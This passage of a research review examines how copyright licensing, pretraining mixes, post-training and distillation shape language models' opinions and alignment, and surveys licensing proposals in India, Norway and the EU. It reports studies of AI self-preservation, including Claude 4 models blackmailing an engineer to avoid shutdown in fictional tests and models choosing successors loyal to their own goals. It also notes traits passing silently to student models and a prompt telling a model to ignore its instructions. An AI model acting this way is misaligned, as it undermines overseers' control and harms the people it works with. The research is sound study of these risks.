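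WildChat, a popular set of example answers, contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. Alpaca, another popular set, consists of machine-written tasks and answers. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral replies about immigration by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of the change came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the share of neutral replies by 1 point and the share of supportive replies by 15.

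These shifts match the stances in the training examples. Of the WildChat examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so they could change a model's stance on immigration without intending to.

Training on ratings made less difference, because in two widely used collections the preferred and rejected answers usually took the same side and differed in length, tone or style. The models therefore learned little about values from them. Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting shifts minimal, although their figures include a 27-point rise in supportive replies on climate change under one training method.

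The same study also used a purpose-built set of 9,453 prompts, each with one supporting and one opposing reply. DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs of answers, strongly reinforced the preferred side if the model already leaned that way, but otherwise moved the model only part of the way towards it. PPO, which uses a reward model and penalises departures from the starting point, had almost no effect.

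This is good evidence that developers can set a model's default opinion, mainly through example answers. But the study did not vary the pretraining text, so it can't show how much of that text's influence remains after later training.

### Whether the new default lasts

Developers can also reverse a default set by earlier training. Liu and colleagues trained 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose answers ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. They then trained each version on a second round of example answers, and a mix somewhere between 40% and 60% Democratic restored an even balance in every version. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to correct an extreme lean, and some sequences of training methods could not restore the balance with any mix.

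Many of the reversed opinions switched back when the researchers partly undid the last stage of training by scaling down the changes it had made to the model's parameters. Models trained towards one party and then the other switched sides on 48 to 59% of the questions tested, compared with at most 1% for models trained towards the same party throughout. Ordinary users would probably not notice this weakness, because telling a reversed model to ignore its instructions and give the other party's answer worked only 2 to 6% of the time. All these stages were part of post-training, so the results apply only by analogy to opinions that come from the corpus.

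Pretraining can also affect the scores a reward model gives, because a reward model is a pretrained language model with further training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models, built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every possible one-word reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same ratings, scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

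Across many such questions, the Gemma-based models' top ten words included an average of five about relationships and none about individual achievement. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained Llama and Gemma models, and it persisted when they trained new reward models on identical data. The two companies' corpora are secret and their models differ in other ways, so this result links values to pretraining in general but not to a particular mix of authors.

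Tice and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the pretraining text. They gave all their models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 rated pairs of answers. The models whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI systems still behaved better than the one pretrained on the ordinary corpus, though this result is about the models' conduct rather than their politics.

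Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that post-trained models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour. They trained small models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews became negative faster at first, then changed more slowly. The same happened with safe and unsafe answers. The initial change was also faster in larger models, and in versions of one model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2 trillion.

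Ji and colleagues explain this by the sizes of the datasets. In their theory, further training worsens a model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining text is 10,000 times larger than the post-training data, the fit to the post-training data worsens 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text.

The experiments only partly support the theory that models return to their pretrained behaviour. Training on negative reviews would make a model more negative whether or not it was returning to that behaviour, and neither test measured opinions. But many companies train existing models further on their own documents. If this weakens the opinions a model gained in post-training, the ones it learned from its pretraining corpus are the most likely to return.

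### Losing and regaining range

A model's default opinion can change without the model learning a new perspective. Dierking and colleagues tested how a one-sided default affects a model's range of views. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one end.

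The models soon chose the favoured answer nearly every time, even on topics left out of the training. They also became worse at giving the other answer when explicitly prompted to take that point of view. By the end, the Llama model almost never switched sides on request in multiple-choice questions. The ability to argue for the other side in free text lasted longer but also declined.

In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the other view. The researchers then briefly trained the Llama model to match answers to views. This restored both abilities to over 90% on new questions and left the default opinion mostly unchanged. A developer may therefore be able to give a model a firm default opinion while preserving its ability to represent other views.

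However, these models could express both sides before the one-sided training, so the practice only restored that ability. No published experiment appears to have removed a group's writing from a corpus and then tried to restore the group's perspective in post-training.

Another result from Dierking and colleagues suggests why that could be difficult. They propose a training method in which the developer sets a target share for each perspective, such as 70% for one and 30% for another. They prove that, in the ideal case, the target changes only how often each perspective appears. Within a perspective, the model chooses among answers as it would after ordinary training on ratings. If a model has learned about a religious community only from outsiders' stereotypes, raising that community's target share would make the stereotypes more common without making them more accurate.

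*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) is more encouraging. It finds that current post-training can reduce a model's range, but presents a method that matches varied sets of answers better than the pretrained model does. Post-training can therefore add something to what a model learned from its corpus. The few thousand news articles that changed Llama 2's answers about China also suggest that small additions can matter when a corpus has little on a subject. Both approaches require suitable material, so to teach a model how a missing community argues, a developer would have to obtain that community's writing or pay its members to produce some.

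### Paying people for ratings

An influential set of ratings that Anthropic released in 2022 contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, all in English. PRISM drew on a much wider group of 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies. But all of them spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

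*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger collection, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. It includes nobody from an African country, and each of its five languages has tens of millions of speakers.

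Before building it, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose between replies to everyday requests. Some choices set traditional or religious values against secular ones, and others set self-expression against economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then sent the same requests to 21 leading models, whose English replies nearly all favoured secular values and self-expression. Those replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. The models leaned less strongly towards these values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional replies in Hindi.

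The lack of variety limits what a model can learn from ratings. In response to "I'm struggling with a loss", one person may prefer a reply that draws on religious faith and another a secular one. If all four replies are secular, the first person can't express that preference. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary replies contained a traditional one.

Asking a single model to write four replies with diverse values raised this figure to 60%. It also made the ratings more useful. In an experiment where GPT-4o chose the preferred replies, models trained on ordinary sets of replies barely moved towards the value GPT-4o favoured, while models trained on the diverse sets expressed that value better than their original versions in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons.

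The models evidently could write traditional replies but rarely did so by default. A perspective the models had not learned would be missing even from the diverse sets, and hiring more raters would not add it. Raters could write the missing replies themselves, but that would take more time and money than choosing between existing ones.

Licensing rules have little effect on the data used in later training, because developers mostly have it made to order. Zhang and colleagues paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, through a data-labelling platform, to judge replies written by a model. Companies write their own principles. A developer that lost many newspapers and forums to opt-outs could still collect ratings as before. Under strict licensing, a model's values might depend less on millions of authors and more on the company and the few thousand people it pays.

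### Training on text that models write

A developer that can't get enough human writing can have a model produce text instead. HarperCollins's reported licence fee comes to about $50 per thousand words for a typical book, while a model can usually write a thousand words for a few cents. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher", usually a stronger model. This can pass on the teacher's values. Bhatia and colleagues think models trained on WildChat became more neutral because GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers, tended to avoid taking sides.

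A student model can acquire its teacher model's opinions even from answers that do not mention them. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of teachers to favour opposite groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. The teachers answered 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary collections, which contained pronoun puzzles, exam questions and school maths problems. The researchers then trained smaller student models from three families on these answers. In every case, the opinions of the two students in a pair differed in the same direction as their teachers'. The size of the difference depended on the training method, the student and the questions.

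*Imprinting* (2026) reports a similar effect for attitudes to harm. Students trained on ordinary tasks moved towards their teacher's attitude, consistently with Qwen teachers and less consistently with Mistral teachers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a teacher that was instructed to love cats and then continued sequences of numbers. A student trained only on these sequences can acquire the preference for cats. This happens most reliably when teacher and student start from the same model, although a broad enough set of questions can pass a trait between different models.

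Removing political content from a teacher's answers may therefore not remove the teacher's political leanings. Through distillation, the student also learns indirectly from the teacher's training text, including work by authors who have since opted out. A model trained only on permitted human text and a teacher's answers could still reflect the opinions in text that its developer had no permission to use.

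Less common views are the most likely to disappear. Suppose 10% of people hold a view, but it appears in only 2% of the teacher's answers. The chance that the view is missing from a set of 50 answers is 0.5% if the answers come from randomly chosen people and 36% if they come from the teacher.

Bhatia and colleagues cite research on "model collapse", in which repeated training on earlier models' output gradually removes the rarer parts of the original data. They also cite evidence that developers can avoid this by keeping the human text and adding machine-written text to it. That research did not measure which social groups' opinions disappeared. Switching to a different teacher model might not restore the missing views, since the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested mostly leaned the same way in English. Asking a teacher model for diverse answers would help only with perspectives it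 can already produce.

A dispute between the United States and China gives some idea of how much distillation takes place. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges. China's commerce ministry replied that developers around the world, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

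The US agencies say that distillation saves time and money, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) links it to US restrictions on chip sales. The dispute is therefore evidence of the scale of distillation, but not evidence that expensive licences cause it. A few billion tokens would be a tiny part of a 15-trillion-token corpus, but they could have a large effect on a model's opinions if the developer used them as example answers in post-training.

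## What a narrower mix means for the robustness of alignment

A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developer intends. Its alignment is robust if it continues to behave that way in situations, languages and communities unlike those in its training. Suppose a model gives sound advice when a parent asks in standard English whether a home remedy is safe for a baby. Its alignment is not robust if it approves something poisonous when another parent asks the same thing in dialect, or about a remedy known only locally. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case in Hausa, a major West African language, in which one of OpenAI's open models described toxic local products as safe.

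Post-training covers only a sample of the situations a model will face, so its behaviour elsewhere depends partly on its pretraining text. A narrower corpus could weaken alignment in four ways. The model might understand some communities poorly, learn different expectations about how AI behaves, see too little abusive text to recognise it, or make the same mistakes as other models. Researchers have measured parts of each, but nobody has varied the licensing rules, so every step from a rule to a model's robustness is an inference.

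### Languages and dialects with little text

Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of model safety in languages with little training text. Developers do most of their safety training in English, and it carries over unreliably to these languages, where models give harmful replies more often and follow ordinary instructions less well. The reviewers attribute these problems to uneven pretraining coverage, a shortage of ratings from native speakers, and tests translated from English that miss local harms.

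Safety training can also make a model less helpful, and *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) measured how this loss varies by language. The study tested four open models in English and five other languages with questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. Another AI model judged whether each reply was more or less helpful than one from a copy of the model without its safety behaviour. Users of most of the other languages lost more helpfulness than English users and got weaker protection. Often the model gave a less detailed answer rather than refusing.

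A shortage of text can't fully explain this. Chinese text is plentiful online, and most of the models protected Chinese users about as well as English users, but Chinese users still lost more helpfulness. Targeted work on a language may matter more than the amount of text available. Thai is the only one of the five languages that Llama 3.3 officially supports, and the model's safety training protected Thai users slightly better than English users, with only a slightly greater loss of helpfulness.

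*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) gives stronger evidence against the idea that models simply don't understand these languages. The models' internal states already distinguished harmful from harmless requests in languages with little text, but the models often failed to refuse the harmful ones. Adjusting how they used the distinction made them safer without further training. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) similarly found that requests in such languages connect only weakly to what models learned about safety in English, though its evidence is correlational. If much of the problem lies in that connection, changing the pretraining text would do little to fix it. But adjusting how a model uses what it has learned can't supply facts missing from its training text, such as that a local product is poisonous.

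Models also do worse with some dialects of English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models answered correctly in standard English and reworded them in African American or Singaporean English. Accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points on one test and by 7 to 20 points on another. The reworded questions were also less predictable to a model trained on FineWeb, especially the Singaporean ones, where accuracy fell furthest. A shortage of dialect text in the training data would produce this pattern, but the study did not test this by varying the training text.

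*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used real tweets because tests on artificially reworded text tend to underestimate the problem. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of six models preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Reward models show the same preference, so post-training can reinforce it.

A rule that allowed only openly licensed or paid-for text would probably make these problems worse, because people write dialect mostly in posts and comments, which such a rule would largely exclude. Opt-outs seem less likely to do so, since they have so far slightly raised the share of smaller languages.

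Developers may be able to repair some of the damage with small collections of local text. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a content filter for Singapore built with local categories of harm and text that mixes English with other languages. It outperformed commercial filters, but simply translating training data from elsewhere made it worse. More careful translation worked in Hindi, where 40,000 filtered examples were at least as effective as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Licensing or commissioning a modest amount of text could therefore help considerably, if someone in the community is willing to supply it.

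### What models read about AI

Tice and colleagues have come closer than anyone else to testing how pretraining text affects the alignment of a finished model. Their models differed only in the text about AI in their pretraining data. The test questions came from writing on AI safety. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the action its developers would not want, before and after identical post-training. In the tests after post-training, the researchers also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

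| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI replaced | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 9% |

Post-training narrowed the differences but did not remove them. It might have narrowed them further if its safety examples had covered the same subject as the test. The examples mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests from users, while the test concerned AI systems that deceive people or seek power. The models were also small, and the test had them choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world.

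Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame a gap in safety training, which then consisted mostly of ordinary chats. When a test put the model in charge of tasks instead, they think it fell back on expectations from pretraining, probably learned from science fiction. They trained experimental models on machine-written stories about admirable AI systems and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to target blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later post-training.

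Most fiction and commentary about AI is still under copyright. If a rule allowed training only on public-domain and openly licensed text, a model would lose the novels and screenplays about murderous computers, but also recent stories about kind robots and most essays on how AI should behave. It would still learn about hostile machines. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", is in the public domain, and its robots wipe out nearly all of humanity. Wikipedia's openly licensed plot summaries cover many later films.

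Losing this material would probably matter less than whether the developer added good examples. Adding them had a much larger effect in Tice and colleagues' experiments, even after post-training. Developers can have a model write these examples, as Anthropic did, so they don't need to license any. They also don't need many, since adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining gave the same 9% after post-training.

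The choice of examples matters. Tice and colleagues also tried adding helpful AI characters to public domain fiction, including a loyal AI companion in *Huckleberry Finn*. These stories worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction, but they wrote their stories to illustrate Anthropic's principles and used different models and tests. A developer limited to public domain books probably could not get the same benefit just by adding helpful AI characters to them.

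Lessons of this kind can also be fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with models of up to 110 billion parameters on a made-up job, choosing ships for trading runs. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-dealing charter rather than maximise profit, then on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit pointed to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those decisions with ones that favoured profit cut the figure to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

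Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. Training on the documents raised the rate at which the model followed these rules from 19% to 53%, which is still far from reliable. A few careless post-training examples could therefore do more harm than losing some science fiction from the training data.

### Whether some toxic text makes a model easier to correct

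In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether keeping abusive text out of training makes a model safer. They used Olmo-1B, a small open model, and trained one version on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a fairly clean set of web text. They trained other versions on the same text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, with the posts making up 5 to 25% of the total.

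The researchers then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which changes a model's internal state as it writes to push it away from patterns associated with toxic text. The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for replies to one set of prompts.

| Method of correction | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
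| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on rated pairs of answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The version trained on 4chan data was more toxic at first but less toxic after every kind of correction. Li and colleagues think this is because a model trained on few examples of abuse mixes its representation of toxicity with unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those ideas too. They think more examples let the model represent toxicity separately. To check this, they trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the models' internal states. The classifiers did better on a model trained on 4chan data, though only by about one percentage point on average.

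The benefit has a limit, because steered models became more toxic again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the text. Li and colleagues also used only tiny models and studied only toxicity. A corpus of trillions of tokens may already contain enough abuse for a model to learn what it looks like.

Tice and colleagues similarly found that a model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI made fewer unwanted choices after post-training than one trained on ordinary text (21% against 34%). This happened only when the documents were spread throughout pretraining. When they were added only at the end, the rate after post-training was about 43%. Bad examples therefore seem to help in some circumstances and do harm in others, and the researchers can't yet fully explain why.

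Opt-outs are more likely to remove text that helps a model recognise falsehoods than to remove misinformation, because misinformation sites rarely refuse AI crawlers. This may be why Fan and colleagues' model became worse at rejecting altered claims. A corpus of freely usable text, by contrast, would contain plenty of prejudice from old newspapers but little from today's forums, so a model trained on it might recognise a nineteenth-century slur and miss a current one. No experiment has tested this. If the problem does occur, a developer could add a small collection of recent abuse, but would need a legal basis for copying the posts.

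### When different models make the same mistakes

Companies sometimes use one model to check another's work. Suppose each misses a tenth of the harmful replies it should catch. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 in 100. If they always make the same mistakes, both miss 1 in 10. In general, when each model misses a share *p* and their mistakes have correlation ρ,

P(both miss) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

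If two models each miss 10% of cases (*p* = 0.1) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5 (ρ = 0.5), both miss 5.5% of cases. They would both miss only 1% if their misses were independent, so the correlation makes the second model much less useful. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. If licensing led every developer to train on the same archives, these shared errors might become more common.

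*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models resemble one another. The study gave more than 70 models 100 requests with many possible good answers, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 replies to each request from every model. A program scored how similar the replies were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. Among the 25 models described in detail, replies from different models had average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o even used some of the same phrases to advertise a range of phone cases.

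Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for replies to unrelated requests, which are bound to be low. Even among pairs of replies that express different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32% score above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But neither team collected human answers, so nobody knows whether people's answers would have been more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the request reliably produced more diverse replies.

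Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that models have strong favourites. In replies from 43 of the original study's models, 90% of the metaphors compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and a stock metaphor is very different from a shared error about medicine or safety.

Measures of shared error have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Because the outcome is the same for every model, some correlation is inevitable. Three people who picked random probabilities between 40% and 60% would have errors with a correlation of almost 0.99, even if they shared no information. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity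 of Monoculture* that the amount of excess agreement depends on what one assumes independent models would do, and on which models and questions one compares.

Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the similarity comes from shared pretraining text, post-training or something else. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace it to pretraining. In two families of open models, replies were already very similar after the first stage of post-training, and later stages added little. Models with no post-training gave varied answers when asked plainly to complete a metaphor about time. But when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help", Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs.

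These favourites were hard to replace in post-training. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, and the model adopted the idea only after five to seven copies. But Fortier and colleagues did not analyse the pretraining text in detail, and a first check suggested that how often a phrase appears in that text can't by itself predict whether a model will favour it.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares Qwen3-14B's answers to 200 questions before and after post-training, with ten answers per question. All ten answers were worded similarly for 1% of questions before post-training and 28.5% after. The paper attributes this similarity to post-training, but the two results may be compatible. Pretraining could teach a model what a helpful assistant would typically write, and post-training could then make it write that way every time.

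If so, shared text influences which answers models converge on, and shared post-training methods influence how strongly they converge. Licensing mainly affects the shared text. Today's corpora already overlap because they draw on the same web crawls. Licensing could increase that overlap if developers fell back on the same free collections or all bought the same few archives, or reduce it if owners sold exclusive licences. Neither effect is likely to be large as long as developers can use the open web, because licensed archives are such a small part of a corpus.

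### The case for curated text

A narrower corpus could also make models safer. Before any correction, Li and colleagues' model trained only on clean text was less toxic than the one also trained on 4chan, and replacing text about AI reduced the rate of unwanted choices in Tice and colleagues' study. This benefit matters most for models that developers release without much post-training, or that other companies train further, since further training can weaken the effects of post-training.

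With licensed text, a developer knows where each document came from, so it can trace an error to its source and remove it. Outsiders also have fewer chances to plant misleading pages. For a specialised use, such as helping doctors in one language, a narrow and predictable model might be the better choice.

However, these safety results come from choosing text by its content, while a licence depends on who owns the text. Free corpora contain partisan news and prejudiced old texts because nobody objects to their reuse. They also contain many scientific papers, so they may keep technical knowledge that a cautious developer would rather leave out. A developer that wants cleaner text can filter the open web without a licensing rule, and can then decide which dialects and communities to keep.

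Predictable answers are also less reassuring when the tests cover only the kind of text the model was trained on. A model trained and safety-tested in edited standard English may do well on every test and still give bad advice in Hausa.

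## Laws and institutions that could widen the range of permitted text

Governments, libraries and communities have proposed several ways for developers to train on more people's writing without simply taking it. The table compares the main proposals by whose text they include, who gets paid and who can refuse.

| Design | Whose text comes in | Who is paid | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence (India's proposal) | Everyone's, if the developer has lawful access | Owners who register their works | Nobody |
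| Extended collective licence (Nordic countries) | Members of a collective body, and similar authors who never joined | Members, and non-members who come forward | Any owner, by opting out |
| Exception with an opt-out (EU law, and an earlier UK plan) | Everyone who hasn't objected | Only owners who object and then sell a licence | Any owner who can send the right signal |
| Opt-in | Owners who have said yes | Whoever negotiates a payment | Everyone, by doing nothing |
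| Public corpus | Whatever libraries hold and may lawfully use | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| Community licence | Text that a community chooses to share | The community, by some users | The community's representatives |

None of these designs obliges a developer to train on the text it makes available.

### India's plan for a compulsory licence

In December 2025 a committee appointed by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a licensing scheme called "One Nation One License One Payment". According to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, developers would automatically receive a licence to train on any copyrighted work they can lawfully access, and owners could not withhold their work. Developers would pay a percentage of the worldwide revenue from their AI systems, including systems they have already trained. A government-appointed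 committee would set the percentage, which courts could review, and a new non-profit body would distribute the money.

One of the plan's stated aims is to reduce bias in AI, and charging developers a share of their revenue could help. A developer would owe the same amount whether or not it added a village newsletter, so adding one would increase only its storage and computing costs. A fixed fee for each work would instead discourage developers from using text with little commercial value.

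The money would reach fewer people than the licence covers, because owners would have to register their works to receive it. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year and pays 1% of it, split equally among 100 million registered works. Each work earns $2, so a publisher with 5,000 titles receives $10,000, enough to justify registering, while someone with a single essay receives $2. Most small authors would probably not register for so little, but their writing would stay in the corpus.

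*India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025), by the European think tank Open Future, objects that only copyright owners would be paid. Open Future had earlier proposed replacing permission for training with a payment based on the use of AI systems, but it thinks the problem extends well beyond copyright. Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology industry, dissented from the committee's plan and asked for an exception with an opt-out. Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* (2026) also favours an opt-out, arguing that the compulsory licence would slow innovation and fail the creators it is meant to protect. If Indian copyright owners behaved like those elsewhere, an opt-out would mainly remove large news sites.

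The plan has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026, but Hindustan Times reported in October that nobody had prepared it yet (*Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months*, 2026).

In July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to order OpenAI to stop using articles from the news agency ANI while their case continued. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge provisionally considered the training to be fair dealing, an exception in Indian copyright law. He also thought that building a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources. A single national licence would avoid that problem. But if his view on fair dealing prevails, developers can already train for free, and only new legislation could make them pay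 as the committee wants.

### Licences that cover authors who never signed

The Nordic countries have a gentler way to license works whose copyright holders haven't been contacted. *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (Axhamn, 2025) traces it to the early 1960s. Public broadcasters had agreements with composers' societies, but finding out which songs belonged to non-members would have cost too much, so the broadcasters asked for a compulsory licence. Lawmakers thought this went too far and instead extended the societies' voluntary agreements to cover non-members.

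Suppose an association representing most of a country's newspaper writers agrees a fee with an AI developer. Under extended collective licensing (ECL), the law then lets the developer use similar articles by writers who never joined, including foreign writers, as *ECL as a solution for training of AI* (2024) notes. Non-members can opt out. Those who don't are entitled to the same treatment as members, and in the standard Nordic model they can also claim individual payment if they prove how much the developer used their work.

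Small and foreign authors may still gain little. The association has to publicise the licence but doesn't have to contact each author, and Axhamn thinks a notice on its website should generally be enough. A Kenyan essayist with one article in a Norwegian newspaper is unlikely to see it. When Nordic countries extended the model to photocopying in schools, the schools often paid a lump sum based on rough statistics from a few institutions. If an association divided $5 million evenly across 10 billion words, an author who had written 100,000 of them would get $50. To claim more, that author would need to show what the developer had copied, which is hard when the corpus is secret. This is an inference from older licences, because AI licences are too recent to have much of a payment record.

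The Nordic model still has the same advantage for the corpus as an opt-out rule, because the work of authors who do nothing stays in. Foged (2026), in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining*, points out that when authors don't opt out of the EU's mining exception, developers may use their work without paying or reporting anything, whereas under an extended licence, authors who don't opt out are entitled to a share of the fee and the use has fixed terms.

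### Norway's agreement for newspapers

After the Mímir experiments showed that newspapers improved Norwegian models, the National Library of Norway signed a contract in December 2025 with Kopinor, which represents the country's authors and publishers. Under Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the library pays 45 million kroner a year, or about 8 kroner per inhabitant, to train language models on newspaper text that is more than a year old. The models are for Norwegian and the languages of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe.

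Owners can withdraw their work from future training, but the library's agreement is conditional on the remaining text being representative "in terms of volume, language, genre, and time period". If most newspapers from northern Norway withdrew, for example, the library could demand new terms or end the agreement. This condition is unusual, because most licences protect the owner's right to refuse without addressing how refusals change the mix of texts. However, the contract doesn't define "representative" or let the library keep a newspaper whose owner wants to withdraw it.

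The agreement also excludes magazines, the weekly press and specialist publications, so the text could represent Norwegian newspapers better than it represents Norwegians. Using work by owners whom Kopinor doesn't represent requires separate approval from the Norwegian Industrial Property Office.

The National Library of Norway may release its models for free, including for commercial use. Its licence bars users from deliberately recreating the training text or building services that mainly replace the newspapers. Other developers can't obtain the newspaper text without making their own agreements with the owners. The library's wider corpus therefore doesn't help a company that finds the Norwegian model too weak for its product and trains its own.

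Few countries could easily copy this arrangement. Axhamn stresses that the Nordic system depends on well-established organisations that both authors and users trust. Norway also has a digitised national press and a government willing to pay for models in a small language. Speakers of a language spread across several poorer countries may have none of these.

### Limits on extended licences in the EU

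Denmark approved its first extended licence for AI in December 2025, but Foged reports that it covers only internal AI tools in schools and workplaces. It would not let a company train a general chatbot on Danish books. Many Danish copyright owners, including the public broadcaster, had already opted out of the EU's mining exception, and they can opt out of this licence too.

Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* describes extended licences as potentially the most balanced compromise but identifies two obstacles. A national licence applies only within its own country, so a developer might need 27 of them to cover the EU. It also can't override the EU's mining exception, so it is useful only for text whose owners have already opted out of that exception.

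Spain published a draft decree for such a licence in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after authors' organisations objected. The draft required developers to stop using a work within ten working days of its owner withdrawing it, but did not specify how to remove the work from a model already trained on it. Norway's agreement avoids this problem by applying withdrawals only to future training, so withdrawn works remain part of existing models.

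### Opt-outs and finer choices

In December 2024, the British government began consulting on four options for copyright law and AI training: leave the law alone, require a licence in every case, allow training without an opt-out, or allow it with one (DLA Piper, 2026). The government initially preferred allowing training with an opt-out, but only 3% of the more than 10,000 respondents supported that option, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. The respondents were not a random sample, and people who expected to lose income had the most reason to reply.

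On 18 March 2026 the UK government announced that it no longer had a preferred option. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains that copying protected works in the UK for commercial training still requires a licence. Since companies can train elsewhere, this requirement may affect where they train more than whose writing they use.

The European Parliament wants to keep the opt-out and make it easier to use. In a non-binding resolution on 10 March 2026, it asked for voluntary collective licences and full disclosure of training data. It also wanted the EU's intellectual property office to manage opt-outs. The European Commission is separately exploring a central register of opt-outs.

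An opt-out register that listed individual works could let freelance journalists and forum users refuse AI training even when the website that publishes them doesn't. But it would also make refusing easier for everyone, and large publishers would probably use it first because they have staff to handle the forms. The share of reputable news in the remaining text might then fall further.

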